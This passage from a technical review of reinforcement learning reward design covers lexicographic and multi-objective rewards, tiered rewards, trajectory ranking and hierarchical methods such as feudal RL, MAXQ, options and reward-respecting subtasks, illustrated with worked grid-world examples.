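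If a utility function did represent this order, the point of indifference would have to exist, at

$$p = \frac{u(B) - u(C)}{u(A) - u(C)},$$

which lies strictly between 0 and 1. An expected sum of rewards is an expected utility, so no single reward can reproduce the strict order over all gambles. Bowling and colleagues don't work through this case, but they note that Hausner gave up continuity in 1953 to obtain utilities with several dimensions.

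Thresholds have a different problem when they apply to averages. With a safety threshold of 90, Careful beats Fast because only Careful passes. Suppose the robot instead tosses a coin before each trip and stays parked if it lands heads, which scores 100 for safety and 0 for speed. Fast then averages 90 for safety and 50 for speed, while Careful averages 99.5 and 10. Both now pass, so Fast wins on speed. Mixing the same alternative into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained problems, where an agent maximizes one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit.

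The four axioms guarantee a reward, but it may have to depend on the whole history. After history $h$, the reward for a further step $t$ is the change in utility, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about how a preference between two futures scales when the same step precedes both. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if all five axioms hold. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) had already shown that some tasks have no such reward. Bowling and colleagues describe one of its examples, in which the agent has to take different actions in two states, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state.

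### When large weights are enough

A designer who only wants the best policy, and doesn't need to rank every gamble, can often get by with a large weight. Take a problem with finitely many states and actions, and the same discount factor for both objectives. It has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at least one of them maximizes any weighted sum. Let $g$ be the smallest non-zero difference in safety between two of these policies and $R$ the largest difference in speed. Then any safety weight

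$$w > \frac{R}{g}$$

selects a policy that is best in the strict order, because even the smallest loss of safety costs more than the largest possible gain in speed. In the table, $R = 80$ and $g = 3$, so any weight above 26.7 is certain to work.

$g$ depends on the environment, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. If two policies differ by one collision in a million trips, $g$ is 0.0001 percentage points and the weight may have to be close to a million. Speed would then contribute so little to the total that errors in the agent's safety estimates could easily outweigh it.

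Giving a secondary objective a smaller weight can keep it from overriding the largest differences in the main one. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains language-model agents that search for information. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct answer, then adds 0.25 times a measure of retrieval progress, also from 0 to 1. A perfect answer therefore always outranks a completely wrong one. But the priority is not strict, because an answer that scores 0.6 with full progress gets 0.85 in total and outranks one that scores 0.8 with no progress.

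### The dispute over scalar reward

Vamplew and colleagues responded to Silver and colleagues' claim that reward is enough. They accept that maximizing reward may explain intelligence but deny that the reward can be a scalar (a single number). They propose a vector with one number per objective instead.

They argue that a weighted sum cannot represent a strict order or certain compromises. They also argue that goals change. An agent that keeps separate estimates for each objective can work out what would be best under other trade-offs and switch as soon as its priorities change, whereas an agent that has learned only from the total has to learn again. They reject Silver and colleagues' suggestion that scalar reward is the general problem and multiple objectives a special case. A scalar is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors also cover scalars, but not the other way round.

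Their biological argument is weaker. They say that one signal couldn't combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But Keramati and Gutkin's drive combines hunger and thirst in one number, and how much food changes that number depends on the animal's state.

In response to the argument about representation, Bowling and colleagues agree that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but point out that each extra goal violates at least one of the axioms. Someone who thinks rational goals must satisfy the axioms will not consider scalar reward defective for being unable to express those goals.

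The main question is whether anyone should want preferences that violate continuity. If the robot gave safety strict priority, it would refuse any increase in collision risk, however small, for any gain in punctuality, so it would never leave the depot. People who say that safety comes first usually mean instead that it has a very large weight, which is compatible with scalar reward, or that it comes first only until it is good enough.

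A reader makes a more practical objection in a comment on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert. The reader suggests that an agent that calculates a vector of values $V$ and combines them with a function $S$ is doing ordinary reinforcement learning with the objective $S(V)$. This is right if $S$ scores each completed history, because the score is then a utility that can be turned into a reward, though the reward may depend on the history. The objection fails for a threshold on averages, which violates the independence axiom, and for a strict priority order over scores that vary continuously, because no suitable $S$ exists.

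The same reader sees two advantages in a vector: people can inspect the separate values and change $S$ while the agent is running. These advantages remain even if a scalar can express every goal worth having, and they are probably the best reason to keep objectives separate.

### Learning in a strict order

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári published an early algorithm for learning with ranked objectives in 1998. It keeps a separate estimate $Q_i(s,a)$ for each objective, picks the action with the highest estimate for the first objective, and uses the next objective to break ties. But estimates learned from noisy experience almost never tie exactly. Suppose safety ranks above speed, and two equally safe routes have safety estimates of 95.01 and 94.99. The agent will take the first route even if the second is much faster.

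Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the 1998 algorithm as a special case of theirs with a tolerance of zero. Their agent starts with all available actions and filters them one objective at a time. With $\Delta_0$ as the full set of actions in state $s$, each filter keeps the actions within a tolerance $\tau$ of the best remaining one:

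$$\Delta_i(s) = \Big\{a \in \Delta_{i-1}(s) : Q_i(s,a) \ge \max_{b \in \Delta_{i-1}(s)} Q_i(s,b) - \tau\Big\}.$$

The agent occasionally explores, but otherwise picks at random from the actions that pass the last filter. With a tolerance of 1, both routes in the example pass the safety filter, and the agent takes the faster one.

Learning has to respect the same order. Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best action in the next state, but here the best action for speed may be one that the safety filter has removed. The update for objective $i$ therefore considers only actions that survive the filters above it:

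$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i + \gamma_i \max_{b \in \Delta_{i-1}(s')} Q_i(s',b)\Big).$$

Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a policy that is best in the strict order. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink suitably, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The tolerance must be above zero but smaller than the difference between the true values of any two actions. Taken literally, this last condition excludes exact ties, the only cases where the second objective matters, so they presumably mean any two actions with different values. They call the condition quite strong, because nobody can generally know in advance how small the tolerance has to be.

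For larger tolerances, a weaker guarantee holds, under which the agent's eventual loss on the top objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. The agent may give up $\tau$ at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a tolerance of 0.1 can lead to a loss of up to 10.

A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms improve the policy on the first objective, and more slowly on the second while keeping the first close to its best level. They treat any further objectives the same way. Skalse and colleagues prove that such an algorithm has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective method it builds on.

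Thresholded versions cap the top objective, so the agent compares $\min(Q_1, C)$ for some threshold $C$ and treats all actions that reach $C$ as tied. This can go wrong because $Q_1$ counts only future reward. Suppose an agent in the key-and-store problem has a fixed number of steps. Its first priority is to eat at least one meal, and its second is to avoid the penalty for holding keys. After its first meal, it expects less than one further meal, so it goes back to searching for keys although it has already met the threshold. The designer can fix this by recording past meals in the state and counting them towards the threshold, but then the agent has more states to learn about.

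Skalse and colleagues tested their algorithms on tasks with a safety cost and a reward, giving priority to safety. In a large grid with unsafe squares, where a random push moved the agent on one step in ten, their value-based agent was the safest but earned no reward. Two of their policy-based agents were about as safe as most of the rival methods and earned the most reward. In a simulated road junction, every algorithm had about as many collisions as a driver acting at random, but the agents still learned to earn more reward by reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, but it could be the wrong behavior for a safety objective, since an agent that can't learn to drive safely should probably not drive.

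They also suggest that a designer could add sub-rewards below the main objective to guide learning without risking the best result on that objective. This use suits reward hierarchies well. Until the agent has seen the main reward, all its estimates for the main objective are equal, so the sub-rewards determine what it does. That would help with the panel of twenty switches if holding a key carried no penalty. With the usual penalty, however, strict priority makes the agent avoid keys before it has found any food, whatever the sub-rewards are.

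### Sorting states into tiers

Zhou, Raman and colleagues, in *Tiered Reward*, build priority into an ordinary scalar reward. The designer sorts states into tiers from worst to best, and all states in a tier have the same reward. In the simplest case there are obstacles, goals and everything in between, which they call background. Obstacles and goals are absorbing, which means that the agent can't leave them. The rewards must satisfy

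$$r_{\text{obstacle}} < \frac{r_{\text{background}}}{1-\gamma} < r_{\text{goal}}.$$

The middle term is the total reward for staying in the background forever. Reaching a goal must be better than this, and hitting an obstacle must be worse.

Rewards that look sensible often break this rule. Suppose lava ends the episode with a reward of $-5$, the goal ends it with $+1$, and every other step brings $-1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that is one step from the lava and ten steps from the goal gets a higher discounted return by walking into the lava ($-5.5$) than by reaching the goal ($-6.2$). The rule would require a lava reward below $-10$.

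Zhou and colleagues prove that any reward that follows the rule leads to a policy that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if, at every time $t$, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle, and it is strictly better on at least one of these measures at some time. They also sampled 1,000 rewards for a small grid world with lava, requiring only that lava scored below background and background below the goal, and 90.5 per cent of these rewards led to a dominated policy. The guarantee doesn't depend on the environment's transition probabilities, but it doesn't determine which undominated policy the agent will choose.

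With $k$ tiers, the rewards must satisfy

$$r_1 < \frac{r_2}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_3}{(1-\gamma)^2} < \dots < \frac{r_k}{(1-\gamma)^{k-1}} \le 0.$$

The agent then treats higher tiers as goals and lower tiers as obstacles. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the key-and-store problem could use rewards of $-10.1$ for searching, $-0.1$ for holding a key and 0 for opening the store. Holding the key forever gives a discounted return of $-10$, while opening the store gives $-0.1$, so the agent opens the store.

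This works only if the episode ends at the top tier. In the original problem, the agent goes back to searching, so the top tier is no longer absorbing and the guarantee no longer holds. With $\epsilon = 1/15$, the full cycle averages $-8.9$ per step and holding the key averages $-0.1$, so the agent holds the key forever. A tier rewards the agent for being in a state, the kind of sub-reward Marklund and colleagues warn about.

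In tests, Zhou and colleagues' rewards led to faster learning than a plain penalty per step, including on the grid with four flags that Ng and colleagues had used for shaping. In another test, DoorKey, the tiers followed the sub-goals of getting the key, opening the door and reaching the goal. More tiers usually helped, but each extra tier multiplies the range of rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the rewards for six tiers can range from 0 down to about $-16{,}800$. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled such rewards to between $-1$ and 0 for neural networks, the rewards for the best tiers became almost indistinguishable, and in one environment learning got steadily worse beyond five tiers.

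### Ranking whole trajectories

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces HERON, a method that applies priority to behaviour the agent has already produced. The designer ranks several feedback signals by importance. A program then compares two trajectories (recorded runs of the agent) on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a margin, normally the signal's standard deviation in the collected data, the better one wins. Otherwise the program moves to the next signal, and it discards the pair if no signal separates them. A neural network learns a reward from these comparisons, using the same kind of model researchers use to learn from human choices, and the agent trains on that reward.

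For writing programs, the signals were the share of tests passed, then the type of error, then similarity to an expert's solution. On APPS, a benchmark of 5,000 Python problems, HERON solved 10.19 per cent within 50 attempts, compared with 9.81 per cent for CodeRL, which uses a hand-written reward. That is about 19 more problems. For single attempts the figures were 1.72 and 1.71 per cent. The gain is small, and the ranking may not account for all of it, because Bukharin and colleagues also multiplied the learned reward by a tuned factor that was larger for better programs. (As with Moyo's multiplier, this would have the opposite effect wherever the learned reward was negative.)

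The difference was larger when they trained a small language model to follow instructions, ranking correctness first, then helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With four other models as judges, HERON's answers beat the starting model's 64.6 per cent of the time on average, compared with 57.1 per cent for a model trained on a weighted sum with decreasing weights. But HERON used a different training algorithm from the weighted sums, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking either. The traffic-light experiments are a cleaner comparison, and HERON beat weighted sums of the same signals there too. It also did better when the researchers changed the cars' speed halfway through training, because its comparisons don't depend on the scale of the signals.

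Margins can also make preferences circular. Suppose the margin is 10 for both safety and speed. Run A scores 80 for safety and 100 for speed, run B scores 88 and 60, and run C scores 96 and 20. A beats B because their safety scores are within the margin and A is faster. B beats C for the same reason. But C beats A because it is safer by more than the margin. These preferences are not transitive, so no reward can match all three comparisons, and a model trained equally on them would give the runs the same score. Skalse and colleagues avoid such circles by comparing every action with the best one.

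### A top objective that is never finished

The main objection to ranking objectives strictly is that if the agent can always improve the top objective slightly, it never pursues the others. If "avoid losses" ranked above "get food" in the key-and-store problem, the agent would never pick up a key, because doing so incurs a loss of at least 1. The grid agent that was safest but earned nothing may have had the same problem, although Skalse and colleagues' other agents did better with the same priorities.

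The simplest way to set priority among objectives is a threshold, so that a robot can attend to speed once safety reaches 90. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas give three reasons to avoid thresholds in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. The designer may not know the right level in advance, an abrupt change from full priority to none may not fit what people want, and a gradual change may be closer to how people value things.

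A set point, such as an animal's ideal temperature, removes the incentive to keep increasing a quantity without limit, because more warmth is worse once the temperature is right. Under a strict priority order, tiny deviations from the set point would still outrank everything else, so the set point also needs a tolerance.

Smith and colleagues prefer diminishing returns. They transform the value $x$ of each objective before adding them up, and their most successful transformation was

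$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each additional unit of gain counts for less, while losses count for exponentially more as they grow. A loss of 1 on one objective cancels a gain of about 4.6 on another, but a loss of 3 cancels a gain of more than 190 million. For large losses this is very nearly a strict priority, but some gain would always outweigh the loss, so continuity still holds. An agent using this function reportedly learned faster than one using a threshold in a set of small test environments.

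The drawback is sensitivity to units. If the designer measured both objectives in units ten times larger, the loss of 3 would become 0.3, and a gain of 0.42 (4.2 in the old units) would cancel it. Smith and colleagues list calibrating objectives against each other as an open problem in the field. A strict order is appealing largely because it needs no such calibration.

### Requirements on subtasks

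People often care how an agent does a task and in what order, as well as whether it finishes. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets people state such requirements in ordinary language. A language model turns the requirements into reward code for a two-level agent, in which the higher level chooses subtasks and the lower level carries them out as options.

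The high-level reward, $\tilde r_H(o^-, s, o)$, depends on the previous subtask $o^-$, the state $s$ and the new subtask $o$, so it can favour a particular order of subtasks. The low-level reward, $\tilde r_L(s, o, a)$, depends on the state, the current subtask and the action $a$, so it can reward the agent for avoiding a stool while carrying eggs but not while carrying apples. The method adds both to the existing rewards for finishing the whole task and each subtask.

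Qian and colleagues prove that an ordinary reward $\tilde r(s,a)$ can't express some of these requirements. If the state doesn't record what the agent delivered last, such a reward can't favour delivering something different next. (Adding the last delivery to the state would solve that particular problem.)

They tested the method in three simulated environments, with GPT-4o writing 24 candidate rewards for each configuration. The table shows how many of the resulting policies met the requirement on subtask order as well as possible, counting only policies that also completed the task:

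| Environment | Requirement | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before starting another | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| iTHOR | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop ingredients in a set order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The state in Kitchen contained enough information for an ordinary reward to work, but only one candidate reward did, because the code had to infer from coordinates what the agent was chopping. A two-level reward is therefore also easier to write. In a separate study, people watched videos and rated how well the agents followed the requirements, from 1 to 5. In Rescue World, the two-level agents averaged 4.64 overall and the others averaged 3.46. On chopping order in Kitchen, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Only 30 people took part, split between the two environments.

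Nothing formally ranks the added rewards below the task reward, so a badly scaled one could stop the agent from finishing the task. Qian and colleagues deal with this after training by discarding policies that don't earn enough task reward, which in effect gives the task reward priority up to a threshold.

### Who supplies the ranking

In all of these methods, people decide what matters most. They order Skalse and colleagues' reward functions, sort Zhou and colleagues' states into tiers, rank HERON's signals and write the requirements for Qian and colleagues' agents. GPT-4o only turns those requirements into rewards. The designers of the 2026 search agents also picked a fixed weight before training. The agent learns to act on a ranking it has been given, whereas Moyo wants it to develop the ranking itself.

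One of Bukharin and colleagues' traffic experiments comes closest to an exception. They named the three most important signals but left their order to tuning, and HERON still beat the weighted sums. They also cite work from 2019 that tunes reward weights automatically. In both cases, a search outside the agent tries different priorities and needs a separate measure of success to choose between them. In a reward hierarchy, the base reward could be that measure. Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since three signals have 6 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million. The search would also require sub-objectives and signals that already exist.

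## Sub-objectives as subtasks inside the agent

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, an agent gets its objectives by dividing its problem into subtasks, smaller learning problems that each have their own reward and stopping rule. Each subtask's reward trains the part of the agent that carries out that subtask, while the base reward still determines which subtasks the agent takes on. This distorts the base reward less than adding bonuses to it does, but it can lead the agent to solve each subtask well and still do badly on the overall problem.

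### Managers and workers

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) splits an agent into a hierarchy of managers, each a small Q-learning program. A manager sets tasks for the manager below it and rewards or punishes that manager for the result. Only the lowest level moves the agent, and only the highest is directly responsible for the task the designer set.

Their main rule is "reward hiding". A manager rewards its worker for carrying out a command even if this doesn't help achieve the manager's own goal. A worker that fails to carry out the command gets no reward, even if it happens to achieve that goal.

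In the key-and-store problem, a manager could command "get a key" and reward the worker whenever it found one. The worker would then learn to find keys before the agent had ever eaten, when there was still no reward from eating for a value function to propagate back.

The same rule makes a change of lock less dangerous. With a fixed bonus of 2 for holding a key, the agent held the key forever once keys stopped working. A feudal worker would also keep receiving its sub-reward for keys, but only when the manager gave the command. The manager's estimate for that command would fall as the meals stopped, and the manager would give a different one.

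Dayan and Hinton also limit the information each program receives. A manager receives a coarse description of the state, and a worker isn't given its manager's own goal. Each program therefore has less to learn.

They tested this on a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a barrier and a hidden goal. They divided the maze into quarters, then divided each quarter again, and gave each area a manager. A manager could order a move to a neighbouring area or a search within the current one. At first the system was slower than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves that didn't carry out any command, but it later became much faster. The same happened after they moved the goal. They made little effort to tune either method, so the size of the gap means little.

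The lower levels had learned moves that the first goal never required. These moves are useful only if the goal changes, so learning them can be wasteful. Dayan and Hinton concede that a worker has to learn every task its manager might set, sensible or not. They also determined the set of possible tasks by how they divided the maze.

### Options and MAXQ

The options framework, which Sutton, Precup and Singh published in 1999, describes such behaviour without any talk of managers. In the notation of Klissarov and colleagues, an option has three parts:

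$$o = \langle \mathcal{I}, \pi, \beta \rangle.$$

The initiation set $\mathcal{I}$ contains the states where the option may start, $\pi$ is its policy, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that it stops in state $s$. The option "search until you have a key" can start in any state where the agent has no key, and it stops with probability 1 once the agent has a key. A high-level policy chooses among options and ordinary actions. A search that takes fifteen steps on average becomes one decision, so the agent can plan further ahead with the same effort.

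An option has no reward of its own. If the agent learns the option by solving a subtask, the subtask provides the sub-objective. The options framework does not specify where subtasks come from.

Thomas Dietterich's MAXQ method, from 1998, has the designer specify them. The designer arranges the subtasks in a graph that shows which subtasks can call which others, and the agent learns a policy for each. MAXQ splits the value of choosing subtask $i$ in state $s$ into two parts:

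$$q(s,i) = v_i(s) + c(s,i).$$

The first part, $v_i(s)$, is the reward the agent expects while it carries out the subtask. The completion function, $c(s,i)$, is the reward the agent expects from the end of the subtask until the calling task is finished. Klissarov and colleagues explain that this split lets the agent ignore, within each subtask, whatever doesn't affect $v_i$. For example, an agent learning to fetch a key doesn't need to record where the store is.

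### Perfect parts and an imperfect whole

An agent can lose reward if it ignores the store when choosing a key. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, food gives +30, and there is no discounting. One key is three steps from the start and ten from the store. Another is five steps from the start and two from the store. The designer provides two subtasks, "get a key" and "open the store".

The best way to get a key is to take the near one, which is three steps away instead of five. From there, the best way to open the store takes ten more steps. The agent has solved both subtasks perfectly and earns $30 - 13 = 17$, but it would have earned $30 - 7 = 23$ if it had fetched the far key.

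Dietterich defined two standards that separate these outcomes. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more base reward. Neither standard guarantees the best possible behaviour. If the store also had an unlocked back door four steps from the start, an agent whose hierarchy required a key would never use that door.

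| Standard | Route | Steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursively optimal | Near key, then store | 3 + 10 | 17 |
| Hierarchically optimal | Far key, then store | 5 + 2 | 23 |
| Optimal without a hierarchy | Back door | 4 | 26 |

In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the trained system moved north at one square near the barrier, although south was better. Dayan and Hinton attribute this to the way they had divided the space.

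The designer could fix the example by adding a sub-reward of more than 2 for finishing "get a key" at the far key. But choosing that amount requires knowing what happens after the subtask, which MAXQ lets a subtask leave out. Hierarchies of abstract machines, a method that Parr and Russell published in 1997, aim for hierarchical optimality instead. The designer writes a partial program that leaves some choices open, and the agent looks for the choices that earn the most reward overall.

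The option-critic architecture, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017, uses no subtask rewards. It starts with random options and adjusts their policies and stopping rules together to increase the base return. Since the options have no objectives of their own, the agent cannot pursue a subtask's objective at the expense of the base return. However, nothing requires each option to be useful by itself, and the options can become copies of one another or shrink to single actions.

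### Subtasks that keep the base reward

Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take a middle course. Each subtask has its own objective, but that objective includes the base reward. An option for the subtask tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{K} \gamma^{j-1} R_j + \gamma^{K-1} z(S_K)\right],$$

where $R_j$ is the base reward at step $j$, $K$ is the step at which the option stops, and $z(S_K)$ is a value for stopping in state $S_K$. Most earlier subtasks replaced $R_j$ with something else. To find the shortest path to a subgoal, for example, one sets it to $-1$ at every step, so the agent no longer notices what the route costs.

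The stopping value defines the sub-objective. Sutton and colleagues describe each state by a list of features $\mathbf{x}$, which might include "has a key" and "is near the store". The agent estimates the value of a state by multiplying each feature by a learned weight and adding the results, which gives $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$. The subtask of attaining feature $i$ then has the stopping value

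$$z^i = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} - w_i x_i + \overline{w}_i x_i.$$

- $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the agent's current estimate of how much base reward will follow from the state.
- $-\,w_i x_i$ takes out what feature $i$ normally contributes to that estimate.
- $\overline{w}_i x_i$ puts the feature back with a more optimistic weight, the bonus weight, which is one of the highest values that $w_i$ takes over time.

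Suppose "has a key" has a weight of 12 and "is near the store" a weight of 3, and the bonus weight for the key is 20. If the agent is near the store with a key, the ordinary estimate is 15 and the value of stopping is $15 - 12 + 20 = 23$. Without a key, both are 3. The difference between the two is the stopping bonus, $(\overline{w}_i - w_i)x_i$, which is 8 with the key and 0 without it.

The option stops in any state where $z^i$ is at least as high as the expected value of continuing. If the bonus weight equalled the ordinary weight, the subtask would be nearly the same as the main task and would teach the agent nothing new. An optimistically high bonus weight makes sense when the ordinary weight varies. For example, a key is worthless while the store is empty, but an agent that has already learned to fetch keys can use that skill when the store fills up again.

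This design keeps the agent from holding a key forever. The option receives its bonus once, when it stops, and loses 1 for every step it holds the key, so waiting can only reduce its total. The option can also choose the right key in the example above. With a bonus of $b$, the near key is worth $-3 + 20 + b$ and the far key $-5 + 28 + b$, where 20 and 28 are what the agent earns after getting each key. The far key is therefore worth 6 more for any value of $b$.

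That calculation assumes accurate value estimates. If they were all still zero, the comparison would be between $-3 + b$ and $-5 + b$, and the option would take the near key. A reward-respecting subtask therefore always includes the negative rewards along the way, but it reflects what comes afterwards only as well as the agent can predict it.

### From subtask to plan

Sutton and colleagues call the whole procedure the STOMP progression, for SubTask, Option, Model, Planning. The agent poses a subtask and solves it to get an option. It then learns a model of the option, which predicts the base reward that the option collects and the state where it stops. Finally it plans with these models by repeatedly updating the value of each state:

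$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_{o}\Big[r(s,o) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,o)\,V(s')\Big].$$

Here $r(s,o)$ is the expected base reward while option $o$ runs, and $p(s' \mid s,o)$ is the probability that it stops in $s'$, discounted for the time it takes. Ordinary actions count as options that last one step.

This update does not include the stopping bonus. The bonus affects what the option learns to do, but the planner evaluates the option only by the base reward it collects and the value of the state where it ends, so the planner can skip a bad option. Potential-based shaping protects the base reward by making the bonuses cancel, whereas here the agent never adds the bonus to its main reward. This protection works only if the models are accurate and the agent can still choose ordinary actions.

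### The two-room experiment

Sutton and colleagues tested the procedure in a small grid of two rooms joined by a one-cell hallway, with 72 cells besides the goal. The agent started in one room and received $+1$ for reaching the goal in the other. Between the start and the hallway was a penalty field, where each step into it gave a reward of $-1$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best route went around the field and gave the start a value of $0.99^{17}$, or about 0.843.

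The subgoal was the hallway, with a bonus weight of 1. Each cell had its own feature, so the bonus applied only in the hallway. While moving at random, the agent learned an option that went around the penalties to the hallway. It then learned the models over 50,000 random steps, although about 20,000 were enough for nearly optimal planning.

They compared this option with one that took the shortest path to the hallway, through the field. The planner found the best policy with either option and with ordinary actions alone, but it was much faster with the reward-respecting option. It was slowest with the shortest-path option, partly because it had to consider a fifth choice in every state that was seldom useful.

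So the shortest-path option only wasted time here, but it would have done more harm in an agent that had to use it. The penalty for one step into the field is larger than the reward for reaching the goal, which is 1 and comes later, so the agent would have finished with a negative return even though it solved its subtask perfectly.

The bonus weight controls how far the option departs from the base reward:

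| Bonus weight | What the option does | Planning with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Goes around the penalties and, in the second room, heads more for the goal | Fastest at first, slower later |
| 1 | Goes around the penalties to the hallway | Much faster than with the shortest-path option |
| 10 | Behaves in between | Still has an advantage |
| 100 | Takes the shortest path, through the penalties | No better than with the shortest-path option |

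Simple arithmetic explains the two ends of the table. The goal is six steps beyond the hallway, so at the hallway it is worth $0.99^5$, or about 0.95. An option with a bonus weight of 0.1 therefore gains more by continuing to the goal than by stopping. With a bonus weight of 100, each step of delay in reaching the hallway reduces the discounted bonus by about 0.9, nearly as much as the penalty for one step, so reaching the hallway quickly starts to outweigh the base reward. Including the base reward in a subtask does not help if the bonus is much larger.

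Sutton and colleagues' rule for the bonus weight would prevent this if the agent followed it. The rule sets the bonus weight to one of the highest values the ordinary weight has reached, and an accurate ordinary weight for the hallway cannot exceed 0.95. Weights of 10 and 100 could come only from a designer or badly inflated estimates. In these experiments, the researchers set the weights by hand.

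The agent's estimates for the main task were also still at zero when it learned these options. The experiment therefore tested whether the option accounts for negative rewards along the way, but not whether it stops in a good place, as the two-key example requires.

### Four rooms and four kinds of option

A larger test used four rooms, four hallways and unreliable movement. The agent moved in its chosen direction two times out of three and otherwise in one of the other three directions. Sutton and colleagues gave it one subtask per hallway and compared the resulting options with three alternatives:

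- Shortest-path options led to the same four hallways.
- Eigenoptions came from rewards based on how the states connect to each other, without regard to the base reward.
- Option-critic options came from the base reward alone, without subtasks.

Planning was fastest with the reward-respecting options, followed by shortest-path options, eigenoptions and option-critic options. Planning with ordinary actions alone began more slowly than with eigenoptions but finished slightly ahead of every other method.

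Sutton and colleagues doubt that this last difference is significant. The measure was the planner's own estimate of the start state's value, and several methods produced estimates above the highest possible value. Taking the maximum of several noisy estimates tends to cause this error. The researchers also measured the returns the plans actually earned, but those were noisier and made the methods harder to tell apart. Even so, options helped the agent reach a good plan sooner but did not give it a better one.

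Option-critic came last even though its options also use the base reward. It had learned to reach the goal almost optimally, but it learned only about states that its options tended to visit, while the planner updated states picked at random. In much of the grid its options looked like random behaviour, and it rarely produced four distinct, useful ones. The comparison therefore shows that its options are poorly suited to this kind of planning, but gives little information about how well option-critic learns by itself.

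### Where the features come from

In all these experiments the researchers chose the hallways, and making that choice is the main part of finding a sub-objective. Sutton and colleagues say that their method reduces discovering options to deciding which features to attain. They suggest that the features might come from an expert or from the hidden units of a neural network.

Sutton's answer to this problem is a larger design called OaK, for "options and knowledge". According to an MIT CSAIL talk announcement, the agent creates a new feature, poses a subproblem of attaining it, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of the solution, and plans with the model. Every component learns continually, and each learned weight has its own step size, which the agent also adjusts.

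The steps are meant to form a loop. If planning with an option helps, the agent should keep the feature behind that option and build further features from those it has. Sutton and colleagues propose that the usefulness of features at every later stage should influence which ones the agent constructs. The base reward would then help determine which sub-objectives exist, which comes close to the layered growth that Moyo hopes for.

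Sutton wants the agent to do this itself because the world is too large for designers to anticipate. In a lecture reported by MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), he said that an agent must be able to become more complex "at runtime", while it is operating. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since founded Oak Lab with Javed, a former student, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

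The 2022 experiments implement the four STOMP steps one after another in grid worlds, using features that the researchers supplied. They leave out feature construction, feedback from planning, and running all the steps at once. Sutton and colleagues expect running the steps together to be straightforward, though they say new issues will doubtless arise. Choosing features is harder, because an agent could form a subtask for almost anything it observes and needs some way to tell which ones are worth the effort.

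### Finding subgoals from experience

Many researchers have looked for subtasks in the structure of the environment. One old idea is to find bottlenecks, small groups of states that the agent must pass through to reach a larger region. The revised survey by Klissarov and colleagues gives a doorway and a key in a video game as examples.

In 2001, McGovern and Barto picked out states that appear often in successful runs and seldom in failed ones. This could identify the key as a subgoal, but only after the agent had opened the store a few times. It would not help with the panel of twenty switches, where the agent almost never succeeds. The Q-Cut algorithm of Menache and colleagues, from 2002, treats the states as a network and looks for the set of connections with the lowest total weight that, when cut, separates the start from the goal. It ignores how much reward the states bring. A doorway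 is a bottleneck whether there is food or a penalty behind it, so the agent still has to learn whether going there serves the base reward.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, try to learn directly how subgoals derive from one another. Their example is a craftsman who needs wood and stone to make a pickaxe and receives a reward only for the pickaxe. The agent first learns to gather wood and stone. It then deliberately obtains one of them, acts at random for a while, and records which new subgoals have become achievable. It repeats this many times and uses the results to build a graph with an arrow from each subgoal to the ones it makes possible.

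The agent uses the graph to decide which subgoals to explore next. It gives priority to those with a large causal effect on the final goal, meaning that achieving them greatly raises the chance of success. The pickaxe needs both wood and stone, so stone has no effect if the craftsman can't get wood, but the two together have a large effect. Choosing subgoals this way takes less training than exploring them at random, and Khorasani and colleagues report that the method also outperformed existing ones in Minecraft.

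An arrow in this graph shows that one thing is a means to another, which the agent can't learn from a bottleneck alone. But the method assumes that somebody has listed the relevant resources, so the agent discovers only how the candidate subgoals are related. The framework also assumes that a subgoal stays achieved once the agent has achieved it, which isn't true of getting a key that disappears when the agent opens the store.

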